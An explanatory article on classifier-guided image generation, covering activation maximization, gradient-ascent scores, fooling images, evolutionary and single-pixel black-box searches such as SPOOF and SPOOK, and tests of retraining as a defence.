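# Classifier-guided generation: steering noise toward a target class with an image classifier

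## What a classifier computes, and what it means to run it in reverse

Classifier-guided generation is a family of methods for making images with an image classifier, a model built to label them. A classifier normally takes a picture and outputs a score for each label it has, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". To generate an image instead, one picks a label (the target class), starts from random noise or a blank canvas, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise that label's score. Researchers took up the method mainly to find out what their networks had learned. Others have since used it to expose weaknesses in classifiers, to steer dedicated image generators, and to make art, as with Google's DeepDream in 2015. The process usually reaches a near-certain score, but the resulting picture is often unrecognizable, and much of the work in this area is aimed at producing pictures that look like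 the target class.

### From pixels to confidence

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph has three for each pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* slides (2025) give the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture, which takes 1.44 million numbers. Many classifiers take a smaller, fixed size. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes the VGG networks, which were trained on colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. An image, x, can therefore be treated as a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and changing the image moves the point. Each number has 256 possible values, so the space holds 256^150,528 different images (a figure with more than 362,000 digits), and nearly all of them look like television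 static.

The VGG networks have 1,000 outputs because Simonyan and Zisserman built them for a yearly contest that uses 1,000 image categories. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain that the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and from search engines, and that people labelled each one by hand with a single category. No category contains another, so the list cannot include both "dog" and a particular breed of dog. The parent collection, ImageNet, is much larger (14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts in August 2014), but "an ImageNet classifier" nearly always means one with the contest's 1,000 classes. The contest's list is fixed and has no entry for "none of these". CLIP, a model from OpenAI, instead scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so any phrase can serve as the target class.

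For each class the network computes a raw number, the logit, which may be negative and has no upper limit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If z_c is the logit of class c, then

p(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes k. The probability that comes out is the classifier's confidence in class c. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works this through for a toy classifier with three labels. The logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog; the exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35; and the confidences are 21, 69 and 10 per cent.

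The confidences depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three leaves them unchanged. A class's confidence is therefore relative to the other labels on the list, and it can rise even if the class's own logit does not. In the toy example, lowering the chicken and dog logits to −4 each raises the confidence for cat from 21 per cent to nearly 99, although its logit stays at 1.0. The formula also makes the confidences add up to 100 per cent for any input, even static. It does not guarantee that a label given 90 per cent confidence is right nine times in ten. That property is called calibration, and the textbook treats it as something to test on data held back from training.

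### Changing the weights and changing the image

The Stanford slides include a photograph of a cat that a badly tuned classifier mislabels. The logit for "cat" is 3.2, but one of the wrong labels has 5.1, so the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 13 per cent. Changing either the classifier or the photograph could raise that figure.

Training adjusts a classifier's weights, the numbers that determine how pixel values combine into logits, while the photographs stay fixed. The VGG networks have between 133 and 144 million weights. Simonyan and Zisserman trained them on batches of 256 labelled photographs. After each batch, they computed the gradient of the error, which is how much the error would rise or fall with a small change in each weight, and moved every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error. They repeated this 370,000 times, which took two to three weeks on four graphics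 processors.

Generation holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The gradient now has 150,528 entries, one for each pixel value, and each entry tells how much the score would change if that value went up a little. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write one step of the process as

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where f is the score to raise and η is the size of the step. This is gradient ascent on the image. The computation is the one that training already uses, backpropagation, which works from the output back through the layers; it merely carries on past the first layer of weights to the pixels.

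"Running the classifier in reverse" is therefore a loose description. At every step, the classifier runs forwards on the current image, and the gradient gives a direction in which to change it. Some searches use only the score, without the gradient. None of these methods inverts the network, and none could, because a vast number of different images share any given score.

Most accounts of the method begin with *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), in which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named it activation maximization. A survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), credits them with introducing the problem. They wanted to know what the units deep inside a network respond to. For a given unit, they started from random pixels and used the gradient to increase the unit's activation step by step, rescaling the image after each step to the average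 magnitude of the training examples. Their networks had learned without labels, from 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12 patches of natural images, so they targeted hidden units rather than classes. To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, though this no longer held for 20-by-20 patches. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to classes. They used a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, in which each output corresponds to a known class. They started from a blank image and raised the score of a chosen class. The resulting pictures showed aspects of that class and were, by their account, the first of their kind from an ImageNet classifier.

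The idea is much older. In *Creation By Refinement* (1988), Lewis trained a network on thirty five-note melodies to classify whether a melody was well formed, then started from a random input and refined it by gradient descent until the network classified it as well formed. He pointed out that any network that learns by gradient descent can be used this way, because its inputs can be treated as another set of weights, attached to imaginary constant inputs. The new melodies moved mostly by small steps and thirds, like the good examples, but did not follow their pattern of beginning and ending on the same note. In *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm* (1991), he applied the method to pictures.

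### A probable label and a probable picture

A classifier is a discriminative model, which means it estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model estimates how probable the images themselves are, either overall, p(x), or within a class, p(x|y), and one can draw new images from it. For example, p(sailboat|x) is the probability that "sailboat" is the right label for image x, p(x) is the probability of coming across x among all photographs, and p(x|sailboat) is the probability of coming across it among photographs of sailboats. Google's *Background*, a page from a course on generative models, notes that a discriminative model might tell sailboats from everything else by a few tell-tale patterns, and can ignore whether the image is a likely one. A generative model has to capture far more, for instance that things that look like boats tend to appear near things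 that look like water.

Now take a white triangle on a flat blue ground. Of all the labels on the list "sailboat" may fit it best by a wide margin, so p(y|x) is high. As a photograph, of a sailboat or of anything else, it is wildly improbable. Bayes' rule connects the quantities:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y).

For a fixed target class, p(y) is constant, so p(x|y) is proportional to the classifier's confidence multiplied by p(x). Suppose the classifier gives the triangle a confidence of 0.99 and an ordinary harbour photograph 0.90, and the harbour photograph is a billion times more probable as an image. A search that maximises only confidence will end with the triangle because it ignores p(x), even though p(x|y) is about 900 million times higher for the harbour photograph. Much of the craft is adding some version of p(x) back, often as an image prior, which is a constraint or model that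 favours images with the statistics of real photographs.

Erhan and colleagues could compare sampling with activation maximization in the same network, because one of the two kinds they studied, the deep belief network, is also a generative model. They could switch a unit on and sample images from p(x|unit on), or they could look for an image that maximizes the unit's activation, which corresponds roughly to maximizing p(unit on|x). Using Bayes' rule, they showed that both methods yield the same picture if the images that go with the unit cluster tightly enough around a single one. In practice the results differed. The samples, or their average, looked like training examples, such as whole digits in the case of handwriting, while the images from activation maximization looked more like parts of images. They did not count this as a failure, because they wanted to learn what a unit detects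 and a part may be the more accurate answer, but someone who wants a picture of the class would.

Classifier-guided generation covers any procedure that makes an image by using a classifier's score to guide a search, with or without a generative model. The term "classifier guidance" has a narrower meaning in the literature on diffusion models, which are generative models that start from noise and remove it over many small steps. There, it means adding a classifier's gradient to each step to move the image towards the target class. The diffusion model contributes p(x) and the classifier contributes p(y|x).

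### Two tests of success

The success of such a search can be judged by the classifier's score for the target class or by whether people see that class in the image, and the two tests can disagree. Zhu and Cangelosi describe how an unrestricted search over pixels fills the image with fine, high-frequency noise that strongly activates the target but is meaningless to people. If the classifier labels such an image with high confidence, it is called a fooling image. An adversarial example instead starts as a real photograph and is changed so slightly that people don't notice and still see the original class, but the classifier mislabels it.

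Ordinary photographs can also get low scores for the class they show. The network that Simonyan and colleagues used to produce their class images gave its top score to the wrong label on 39.7 per cent of the contest's validation photographs, and on 17.7 per cent the right label was not among its top five. Some of these errors occur because the contest accepts only one label per photograph, even for a picture of a dog on a sofa. Even so, a low score is weak evidence that an image does not show the class.

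In 1988, Lewis had anticipated the opposite problem, that bad inputs can get high scores. He argued that for a network to yield more than one creation, many inputs must receive the same judgement, and these may far outnumber the inputs anyone would accept. His example was a tiny network that had learned the exclusive-or rule, "true if exactly one of the two inputs is 1", from its basic cases. The network also output "true" along most of the diagonal line between the two correct points, including the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which was not in its training data. Adding the midpoint to the training set as a counterexample removed the error, and he recommended doing the same with any bad creation and training again. The ImageNet contest's training set contains photographs of its 1,000 categories but no such counterexamples.

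Asking people to judge generated images is slow, so researchers often rely on automatic measures. The Inception Score is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones in a classifier's feature space (the values in one of its inner layers), and a lower FID means the two sets are closer. Both measures depend on a classifier, so a good score on either doesn't replace having people look at the images.

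## Climbing the class score with gradients

A search that follows gradients needs five settings: the score to raise, the image to start from, the size of each step, the range of values a pixel may take, and a rule for stopping. The rest is a short loop. For a target class c it runs as follows:

```
x = starting image
repeat up to T times:
    run the classifier on x to get the confidences p
    if p[c] >= threshold: return x
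    g = gradient of the chosen score with respect to x
    x = x + step_size * g
    clip every value of x to the allowed range
return x
```

The test comes before the update, so an image that passes it leaves the loop unchanged.

### Start, step, range and stop

Simonyan and colleagues started their class images from all zeros. They had trained their network on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so zeros represented that average, which they added back at the end. Random pixels are the other common starting point. Starting from a photograph also works, but it usually produces an adversarial example.

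In the lecture slides *Gradient Ascent*, Athitsos demonstrates the effect of step size by trying to make ResNet50V2, an ImageNet classifier with 192 layers, assign each of 24 photographs to 11 wrong classes in turn. His code rescales every gradient to length 1, multiplies it by the step size, and stops after 200 steps if it hasn't reached the target class. With a step size of 1, 239 of the 264 attempts (90.5 per cent) succeeded. With a step size of 10, 259 succeeded (98.1 per cent), but the images were noisier and further from the originals. Even the larger step changes each pixel only slightly. The network takes 150,528 values between −1 and 1, so a step of length 1 spread over all of them shifts a typical value by about a third of one of the 256 brightness levels, and a step of length 10 shifts it by about three levels.

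Without the rescaling, a good step size depends on how steep the score is, and people find it by trial. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) uses a step size of 0.1 on classifiers for 32-by-32-pixel images. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) uses 0.2 to raise CLIP's similarity between an image and a phrase. The two step sizes can't be compared because the scores have different scales.

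The update can push a pixel value below 0 (black) or above 1 (full brightness). The loop above clips any such value to the nearest limit. Fort and Whitaker instead had the search adjust an unbounded number u for each pixel value and computed the value as ½ + ½ tanh(u), which always lies between 0 and 1. Athitsos let the values drift out of range, saved the finished image to a file, then reloaded it and ran the classifier again to check that the image kept its new label. This check is sensible with any of these methods, because ordinary image files store whole numbers and the search works in fractions.

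The loop can stop at a chosen confidence, after a fixed number of steps, or at whichever comes first. Zhu and Cangelosi always ran 1,000 steps, and Fort and Whitaker ran 100. A fixed number suits a search that raises a logit, because a logit has no upper limit and so no obvious stopping value.

### Three scores and their gradients

The score can be the target's logit z_c, its probability p_c (the confidence), or the logarithm of that probability. The difference is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

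z_k = w_k · x + b_k.

Here w_k is the list of weights for class k, one per pixel value. The gradient of the target's logit is simply w_c, whatever the image. For the log-probability, the softmax formula gives

log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k),

and differentiating the second term produces an average of all the classes' weights, each counted in proportion to its current probability:

∂ log p_c / ∂x = w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k.

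Because the probabilities add up to 1, the right-hand side also equals Σ_k p_k (w_c − w_k). Each step therefore moves the image towards the target and away from its rivals, and the rival with the most confidence at that moment counts most. The gradient of the plain probability is the same expression multiplied by p_c:

∂p_c / ∂x = p_c (w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k).

In a deep network, the same formulas hold with w_k replaced by the gradient of logit k at the current image. That gradient changes as the image changes, so the loop has to recompute it at every step.

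### Two pixels, three classes

Suppose an "image" has two pixels, and a linear classifier has three classes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and no bias terms. Class 1 is the target, and the score is its log-probability. The starting image is (0, 0), the step size is 1, and the pixels may take any value.

| Steps taken | Image | Logits | Confidences | Next gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
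| 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.42, −0.15) |
| 2 | (1.42, −0.15) | 1.42, −0.15, −1.27 | 0.79, 0.16, 0.05 | (0.27, −0.11) |

At the start the three classes are equally likely and their weights average to (0, 0), so the gradient equals the target's weights, (1, 0). After one step the weighted average is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (−1, −1), or about (0.58, 0.15), which leaves a gradient of (0.42, −0.15). The second step therefore raises the first pixel again and also lowers the second. The second pixel doesn't affect class 1's logit, so lowering it raises the confidence only because class 2, now the more likely of the other two classes, loses more probability than class 3 gains. If the second pixel had stayed at 0, the confidence would have reached 0.77 instead of 0.79.

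Each step up the logit's gradient is (1, 0), so the second pixel never changes, and two steps lead to (2, 0), where the confidence is 0.87. Climbing the probability is slower because the factor p_c shortens every step. Two steps raise the confidence from 0.33 to 0.45 and then to 0.57. Starting from (−5, 5), climbing the probability hardly changes the image, because the classifier gives class 1 a probability of about 0.000045 there, which makes the probability's gradient about 22,000 times shorter than the log-probability's.

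### Which score gives the better picture

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit. Their search looked for an image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S_c is the logit and the second term is a penalty on large pixel values. Their reason was the effect that the second pixel has in the example: a search can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of the other classes, and they wanted it to work on the target class alone. They also tried climbing the probability, and found the results "not visually prominent". Zhu and Cangelosi gave the same reason for using logits in 2025.

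Climbing the logit also has a weakness, because it does nothing to keep the logits of rival classes low. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* gives the example of two similar antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. An image made to raise the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit strongly as well, and a rival's logit can end up higher than the target's. In the two-pixel classifier, this would happen if class 2 had the weights (2, 1), because every step that added 1 to the target's logit would add 2 to its rival's. Anyone who climbs the logit should therefore check that the classifier assigns the final image to the target class.

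In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) argued for using the gradient of the log-probability. Taking logarithms turns the product p(y|x) · p(x) in Bayes' rule into a sum, so a search for probable images of the class should add the gradient of log p(y|x) to the gradient of log p(x). The logit's gradient is only part of the gradient of log p(y|x). They suspected that earlier searches on the plain probability had done badly because its gradient vanishes when the probability is close to zero, not because of the terms for the other classes. The log-probability's gradient keeps those terms without the factor that makes the plain probability's gradient vanish, and they reported that it worked well in their own experiments.

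The gradients of the probability and the log-probability point in the same direction and differ only in length, so a search that rescales each gradient to length 1, as Athitsos does, follows the same path with either. If short gradients were the only problem, switching to the log-probability should fix it. Simonyan's objection is about the gradient's direction, so it applies to both the probability and the log-probability.

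Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had tried all three, and in *Feature Visualization* (2017) they reported that logits gave better-looking images and that the log-probability seemed no better than the plain probability. They gave no measurements, but their experience favours Simonyan's explanation for searches on bare pixels. They added that the probability loses its disadvantage when a strong generative model constrains the image, and is then a principled objective. The experiments in Nguyen and colleagues' Plug & Play paper all used a learned model of images, so the two reports are compatible. A search that uses only a classifier does better with the logit, while one that also has a good p(x) can use the log-probability.

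### Near-certainty on AlexNet

Simonyan and colleagues published images but did not report the classifier's confidence in them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, repeated their method with some changes to see how high the confidence could go. They used gradient ascent on the plain probability given by a copy of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. They started from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus faint random noise, with a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and stopped when the confidence in the target class reached 99.99 per cent.

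The search quickly reached the threshold of 99.99 per cent confidence, but the published pictures, which covered 20 classes, were mostly unrecognizable. The same network gave real photographs much lower confidence, with a median of 86.7 per cent across the validation photographs it labelled correctly. Passing the threshold was therefore no sign that a picture had come to look like a real photograph.

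Nguyen and colleagues also ran the search with a penalty like Simonyan's, multiplying the image by 0.99 at every step so that pixel values shrank towards the average. The pictures became more recognizable, and the average confidence fell to 98.6 per cent. With a smaller step size and some blurring, many classes never reached 99 per cent, though some of the pictures were clearer. Simonyan's own class images, which had the penalty from the beginning, contain recognizable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. The two papers had different aims, so their results don't contradict each other. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to show what the network had learned about a class, while Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know how confident it could be about a picture that shows nothing.

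### Different random starts

A linear classifier's log-probability has no separate peaks, so the starting image has little effect on where the search heads. A deep network's score has many local optima, images whose score no small change can raise, and the starting noise helps determine which one the search reaches. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their penalized search with fresh draws of noise, they got a different image for the same class each time.

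Searches from different random images often converge to similar results, according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, as most of Erhan and colleagues' nine starts did in 2009. Nguyen and colleagues' Plug & Play paper explains that a search which adds no noise at each step can get variety only from its starting point, and tends to end in one or a few kinds of image. These findings are consistent if different starts change the details of the picture but not its type. Ten runs for "goldfish" would then give ten different images, but with far less variety than ten photographs of goldfish. Starting from averages of different groups of training photographs, or adding a little noise at each step, gives somewhat more variety.

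### What failure looks like

The most common sign of failure is speckle, the high-frequency noise that Zhu and Cangelosi describe. In one demonstration, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* starts from random pixels and raises the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The result is speckle that the network labels "bell pepper" but no person would. Choosing a better step size does not remove the speckle. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that they tuned theirs carefully and still got noise. In long runs, some of what the network really detects also tended to appear, but the noise dominated. They traced part of the noise to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones. When the gradient is computed backward through these layers, it picks up a checkerboard pattern, which each update then adds to the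 image.

When a mild constraint suppresses the speckle, repeated parts often appear instead. The bell-pepper search then produces several pieces of pepper scattered over the picture, but no whole pepper. According to the survey, this happens because a search that changes pixels one by one can easily add another patch of shiny green skin but can't easily make distant parts of the picture fit together. Zhu and Cangelosi saw whole objects repeat. Their images for MobileNet, a small classifier designed for phones, contained clusters of ladybirds or butterflies where a photograph would usually have one.

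The third sign is saturated, unnatural colour. A linear classifier can produce it because its logit has the same gradient at every image, so a search with clipping pushes each value with a positive weight to the maximum and each value with a negative weight to zero. Every pixel then has its red, green and blue either fully on or fully off, which allows only eight colours, among them pure magenta, cyan and yellow. Deep networks are not linear, but Miao and Matveev list extreme pixel values among the possible causes of high activations. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the results of penalizing large values as mostly grey images with a few edges and colour patterns in strategic places, which still look unnatural in many cases.

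Newer networks have the same problems. Fort and Whitaker got noise-like patterns when they optimized pixels directly against CLIP, although the match with the target was often nearly perfect. *VITAL* (2025) reports that even recent methods with built-in constraints produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant features on modern networks, and that their images become harder to interpret as the networks get larger. It proposes matching the network's internal activations to those that real images produce, instead of maximizing a score.

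## Searching without gradients: evolution and single-pixel changes

Computing a gradient requires access to the classifier's weights. Someone who can see only the scores, perhaps because the classifier runs on a company's server, can still raise the target's score by changing the image a little, running the classifier again, and keeping the change if the score has gone up. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, use the term "black-box" for searches like this, where a candidate's performance can be measured but the function that computes it is hidden.

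With the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, such a search might start at (0, 0), where class 1 has a confidence of 0.33. Setting the second pixel to 0.5 lowers the confidence to 0.31, so the search discards that change. Setting the first pixel to 0.8 raises it to 0.61, and then setting the second to −0.4 raises it to 0.62, so the search keeps both changes. The choice between the probability and its logarithm no longer matters, because the search only checks whether the score increased, and the two always increase together.

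The drawback is that these searches need many trials. One gradient shows which way to adjust all 150,528 values of an image, whereas one trial shows only whether a single change helped. The gradient searches above took 100 to 1,000 steps, while the black-box searches below run the classifier thousands of times for each class, often 50,000.

### One champion for every class

A search that follows a single image can get stuck at a local optimum. Evolutionary algorithms reduce this risk by randomly altering a population of candidates and keeping the best. Nguyen and colleagues made most of their fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites and used gradient ascent as a supplement.

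MAP-Elites divides possible results into cells and keeps the best candidate found for each one. Mouret and Clune give the example of looking for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. Nguyen and colleagues made each class a cell, so for ImageNet the archive held 1,000 champions. At each step the algorithm picked a champion at random, such as the one for "goldfish", and made an altered copy. It then ran the classifier on the copy to get a confidence for every class, and the copy replaced the champion of any class in which it scored higher, including unrelated ones such as "school bus".

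Mouret and Clune cite evidence that these jumps between targets, known as goal switching, lead to higher scores than a separate search for each cell. But goal switching doesn't explain why the images are unrecognizable, because Nguyen and colleagues got the same results, using more computation, when they evolved images for one class at a time.

They stored the images in two ways. With direct encoding, the algorithm kept a separate number for every pixel value, starting from random noise. At first, each number had a 10 per cent chance of changing whenever the algorithm copied an image, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations.

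The alternative was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Running it on every pixel draws the picture. Its units compute simple functions such as sines and Gaussians (bell curves). Passing the horizontal coordinate through a Gaussian makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and passing the vertical coordinate through a sine makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. Evolution alters the network's weights, connections and functions, so a single mutation can change the entire image in a regular way.

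Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped for recognizable images from CPPNs and did not set out to fool the network. They had good reason for this hope, because users of the website Picbreeder had bred CPPN images into pictures of recognizable objects by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. AlexNet's top label for these pictures often matched the name the breeder had given.

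### Digits, starfish and baseballs

The first experiments used LeNet, a small classifier for handwritten digits that gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. With direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with 99.99 per cent confidence, though they looked like static. The CPPN images reached the same confidence within a few generations. They had more strokes and regular shapes but still did not look like digits. Some shared features with the target digit, as images for "1" tended to contain vertical bars and images for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half.

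LeNet was trained on only 60,000 images, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network trained on more data would be harder to fool. Direct encoding did much worse on AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99 per cent. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 generations, which is about AlexNet's confidence in photographs it labels correctly.

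Few people would have guessed the class of a CPPN image, but many could see the connection once they knew it. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Evolution had found features that set a class apart from the other 999, and an image could score highly without the rest of the object. (The later section on why a top score need not mean a resemblance discusses this explanation.) Many images also repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies were adding to the score and were not just a by-product of using CPPNs.

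Dogs and cats were the hardest targets. ImageNet has far more classes for them than for, say, cars, and the paper offers two explanations. The network may have learned these animals better because it saw so many of them. Or an image that suits "Japanese spaniel" may suit "Blenheim spaniel" almost as well, so the softmax splits the confidence between the two. The experiment can't separate them, and both explanations may be right.

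A few of the images did resemble their class, including a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard and a bagel. The team entered a selection in a juried student art exhibition that accepted 35.5 per cent of submissions. The jury accepted the work and gave it an award.

Picbreeder's users made recognizable pictures with the same kind of network, so the encoding can't be the whole problem. In Picbreeder, people rather than a classifier chose the images, and they had no fixed target, which may matter too. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) report in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that evolution with a single objective fails to reproduce even a known Picbreeder image, while searches that also reward variety do better. They also reran Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take both images and text, in place of the people. The models had no target class and picked parents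 from 15 images at a time for 20 generations. The resulting archive was less varied and less sharp than the human one. Giving the models many different personalities increased the variety but also let nondescript, noisy and possibly adversarial images spread.

### Teaching the network what a fooling image is

An obvious remedy, which Lewis recommended in 1988, is to add the bad creations to the training set as counterexamples. Nguyen and colleagues put their CPPN images into an extra class, "fooling images", trained a new network on the enlarged set, and ran the evolution again on that network.

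Training on fooling images did not protect the digit networks against new ones. Each network in a series of 15 was trained on the images that had fooled its predecessors, and by the end fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 72.5 per cent for the fourth network and 76.1 per cent for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth. All the networks still classified real digits about as well as the first.

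With ImageNet, one round of training on fooling images cut the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, without changing accuracy on real photographs. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and trained a new AlexNet for around ten days.

The retrained network had learned to spot the style of CPPN images, whether or not they depicted anything. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognizable images from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. They suggest that this style is easy to tell from photographs but hard to tell from handwritten digits, which would explain why the remedy worked for the photograph network but not for the digit network. The drop to 11.7 per cent is therefore evidence of protection against CPPN images only. Nguyen and colleagues did not report trying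 direct encoding or gradient ascent on the retrained network.

### SPOOF: one value at a time

A decade later, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, did away with the population and the pattern networks. Their algorithm works on a single image that starts out entirely black:

```
x = black image
repeat T times:
    x_new = copy of x
    pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels
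    set that value in x_new to a random number between 0 and 1
    if confidence(x_new, target) > confidence(x, target):
        x = x_new
return x
```

They ran it for 50,000 trials per class on three ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer that processes an image as 16-by-16-pixel patches). The median confidence reached 99.61 per cent on ViT-B/16 with 3.62 per cent of the pixels changed, 98.02 per cent on ResNet-50 with 1.25 per cent changed, and 96.85 per cent on AlexNet with 2.35 per cent changed. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is roughly 1,800 coloured dots on black for ViT-B/16 and 630 for ResNet-50.

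The medians don't show that confidence stayed low for some classes. Mean confidence was only 79.53 per cent on ResNet-50 and 75.42 per cent on AlexNet. On ViT-B/16 it was 99.41 per cent, so hardly any class stayed low. ViT-B/16 was also the quickest to fool, with a median confidence of 95 per cent after 13,700 trials.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the evolutionary searches. With the original settings on AlexNet, they got medians of 90.81 per cent for CPPNs and 25.89 per cent for direct encoding, close to the earlier figures. When they raised the budget for direct encoding from 8,000 trials per class to 50,000 and used a larger population, its median rose to 99.91 per cent. Direct encoding had therefore done poorly on ImageNet mostly because the search, slowed by AlexNet's large training set, was stopped too soon.

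The starting image affects how quickly SPOOF succeeds. Black worked best, white was a little slower, and random pixels were the worst. SPOOF's main advantage over CPPNs is speed. With 50,000 trials per class, it took between 12 minutes and 1.7 hours to run all 1,000 classes on one graphics processor, while CPPN evolution took more than 73 hours. However, directly encoded evolution on ViT-B/16 was about as fast as SPOOF and reached a median of 95 per cent.

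The paper includes its own test of retraining. For each classifier and each kind of search, Gupta and colleagues added 10,000 of the resulting fooling images as a 1,001st class, retrained the classifier and searched again. The median confidences before and after, in per cent, were:

| Classifier | CPPN evolution | Direct encoding | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 → 83.97 | 99.91 → 99.72 | 96.85 → 97.24 |
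| ResNet-50 | 51.62 → 60.05 | 79.51 → 2.60 | 98.02 → 99.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 → 75.42 | 99.49 → 99.95 | 99.61 → 99.99 |

Retraining slowed SPOOF but did not stop it. Only direct encoding on ResNet-50 became far less effective. The figures for SPOOF after retraining come from 150,000 trials per class instead of 50,000, so they don't show that retraining made the classifiers easier to fool.

The AlexNet result for CPPNs seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which the same kind of retraining cut the median from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. Both experiments used a similar search and added a similar number of images. The most obvious difference is that Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, while Gupta and colleagues froze everything except the last layer. Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, which may not be enough if those features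 respond to a fooling image much as they do to a real starfish. The *SPOOF* paper concludes that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but its evidence supports this only for quick retraining of the last layer. It doesn't show how SPOOF would perform against a network trained from the beginning with such images.

### SPOOK: from labels to embeddings

Many systems now use image encoders that have no fixed list of classes. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images should get similar embeddings. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and compares their embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Even a good match scores only around 0.3. DINOv3 is an encoder trained on images alone.

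*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied the same hill climbing to CLIP and DINOv3. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "a photo of a Irish water spaniel". DINOv3 takes no text, so its score was the image's similarity to a prototype, the average embedding of 50 photographs of the class. The search started from a white canvas, was again limited to 50,000 trials, and never revisited a value after accepting a change to it.

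They then checked which of 1,000 targets the finished image matched best. The intended target came first in 94.1 per cent of cases with CLIP and 85.8 per cent with DINOv3. The search had edited roughly 440 of the 150,528 values (0.29 per cent) for CLIP and 920 (0.61 per cent) for DINOv3. The results look like blank paper with a few coloured specks. The CLIP images still had an average similarity of 0.33 to their phrase, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class.

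When Gupta and colleagues changed the same number of values at random, the target came first in 0.1 per cent of cases, which is exactly chance. The effect therefore depends on the search selecting the specks, since an arbitrary sparse pattern doesn't produce it. When they started from random noise instead of a white image, the success rate also fell to 0.1 per cent. They think that a few hundred specks can dominate an embedding when the rest of the image is empty, but have little effect in a busy image.

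A SPOOK image might conceivably be a very faint sketch of its target, with features in common with a photograph that people fail to notice. The interpolation test looks for this by blending the two images pixel by pixel:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x_SPOOK + t · x_photo,

where t runs from 0 to 1. If the specks were a weak version of what the photograph shows, adding more of the photograph should keep the similarity high or raise it. Instead it usually fell sharply, and recovered only when the blend was almost entirely photograph. On the way from the white canvas to the SPOOK image, by contrast, it rose. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the encoder can reach the same target by two separate routes, one through natural image content and one through specks that mean nothing to a person.

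The test makes the faint-sketch idea unlikely, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. A half-strength photograph is a busy background, and specks had already failed on busy backgrounds in the noise experiment. An even blend of two photographs of different spaniels might also score below either original. The test didn't measure this, because its three paths ran between a blank canvas, a SPOOK image and a photograph.

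### Filters and image search

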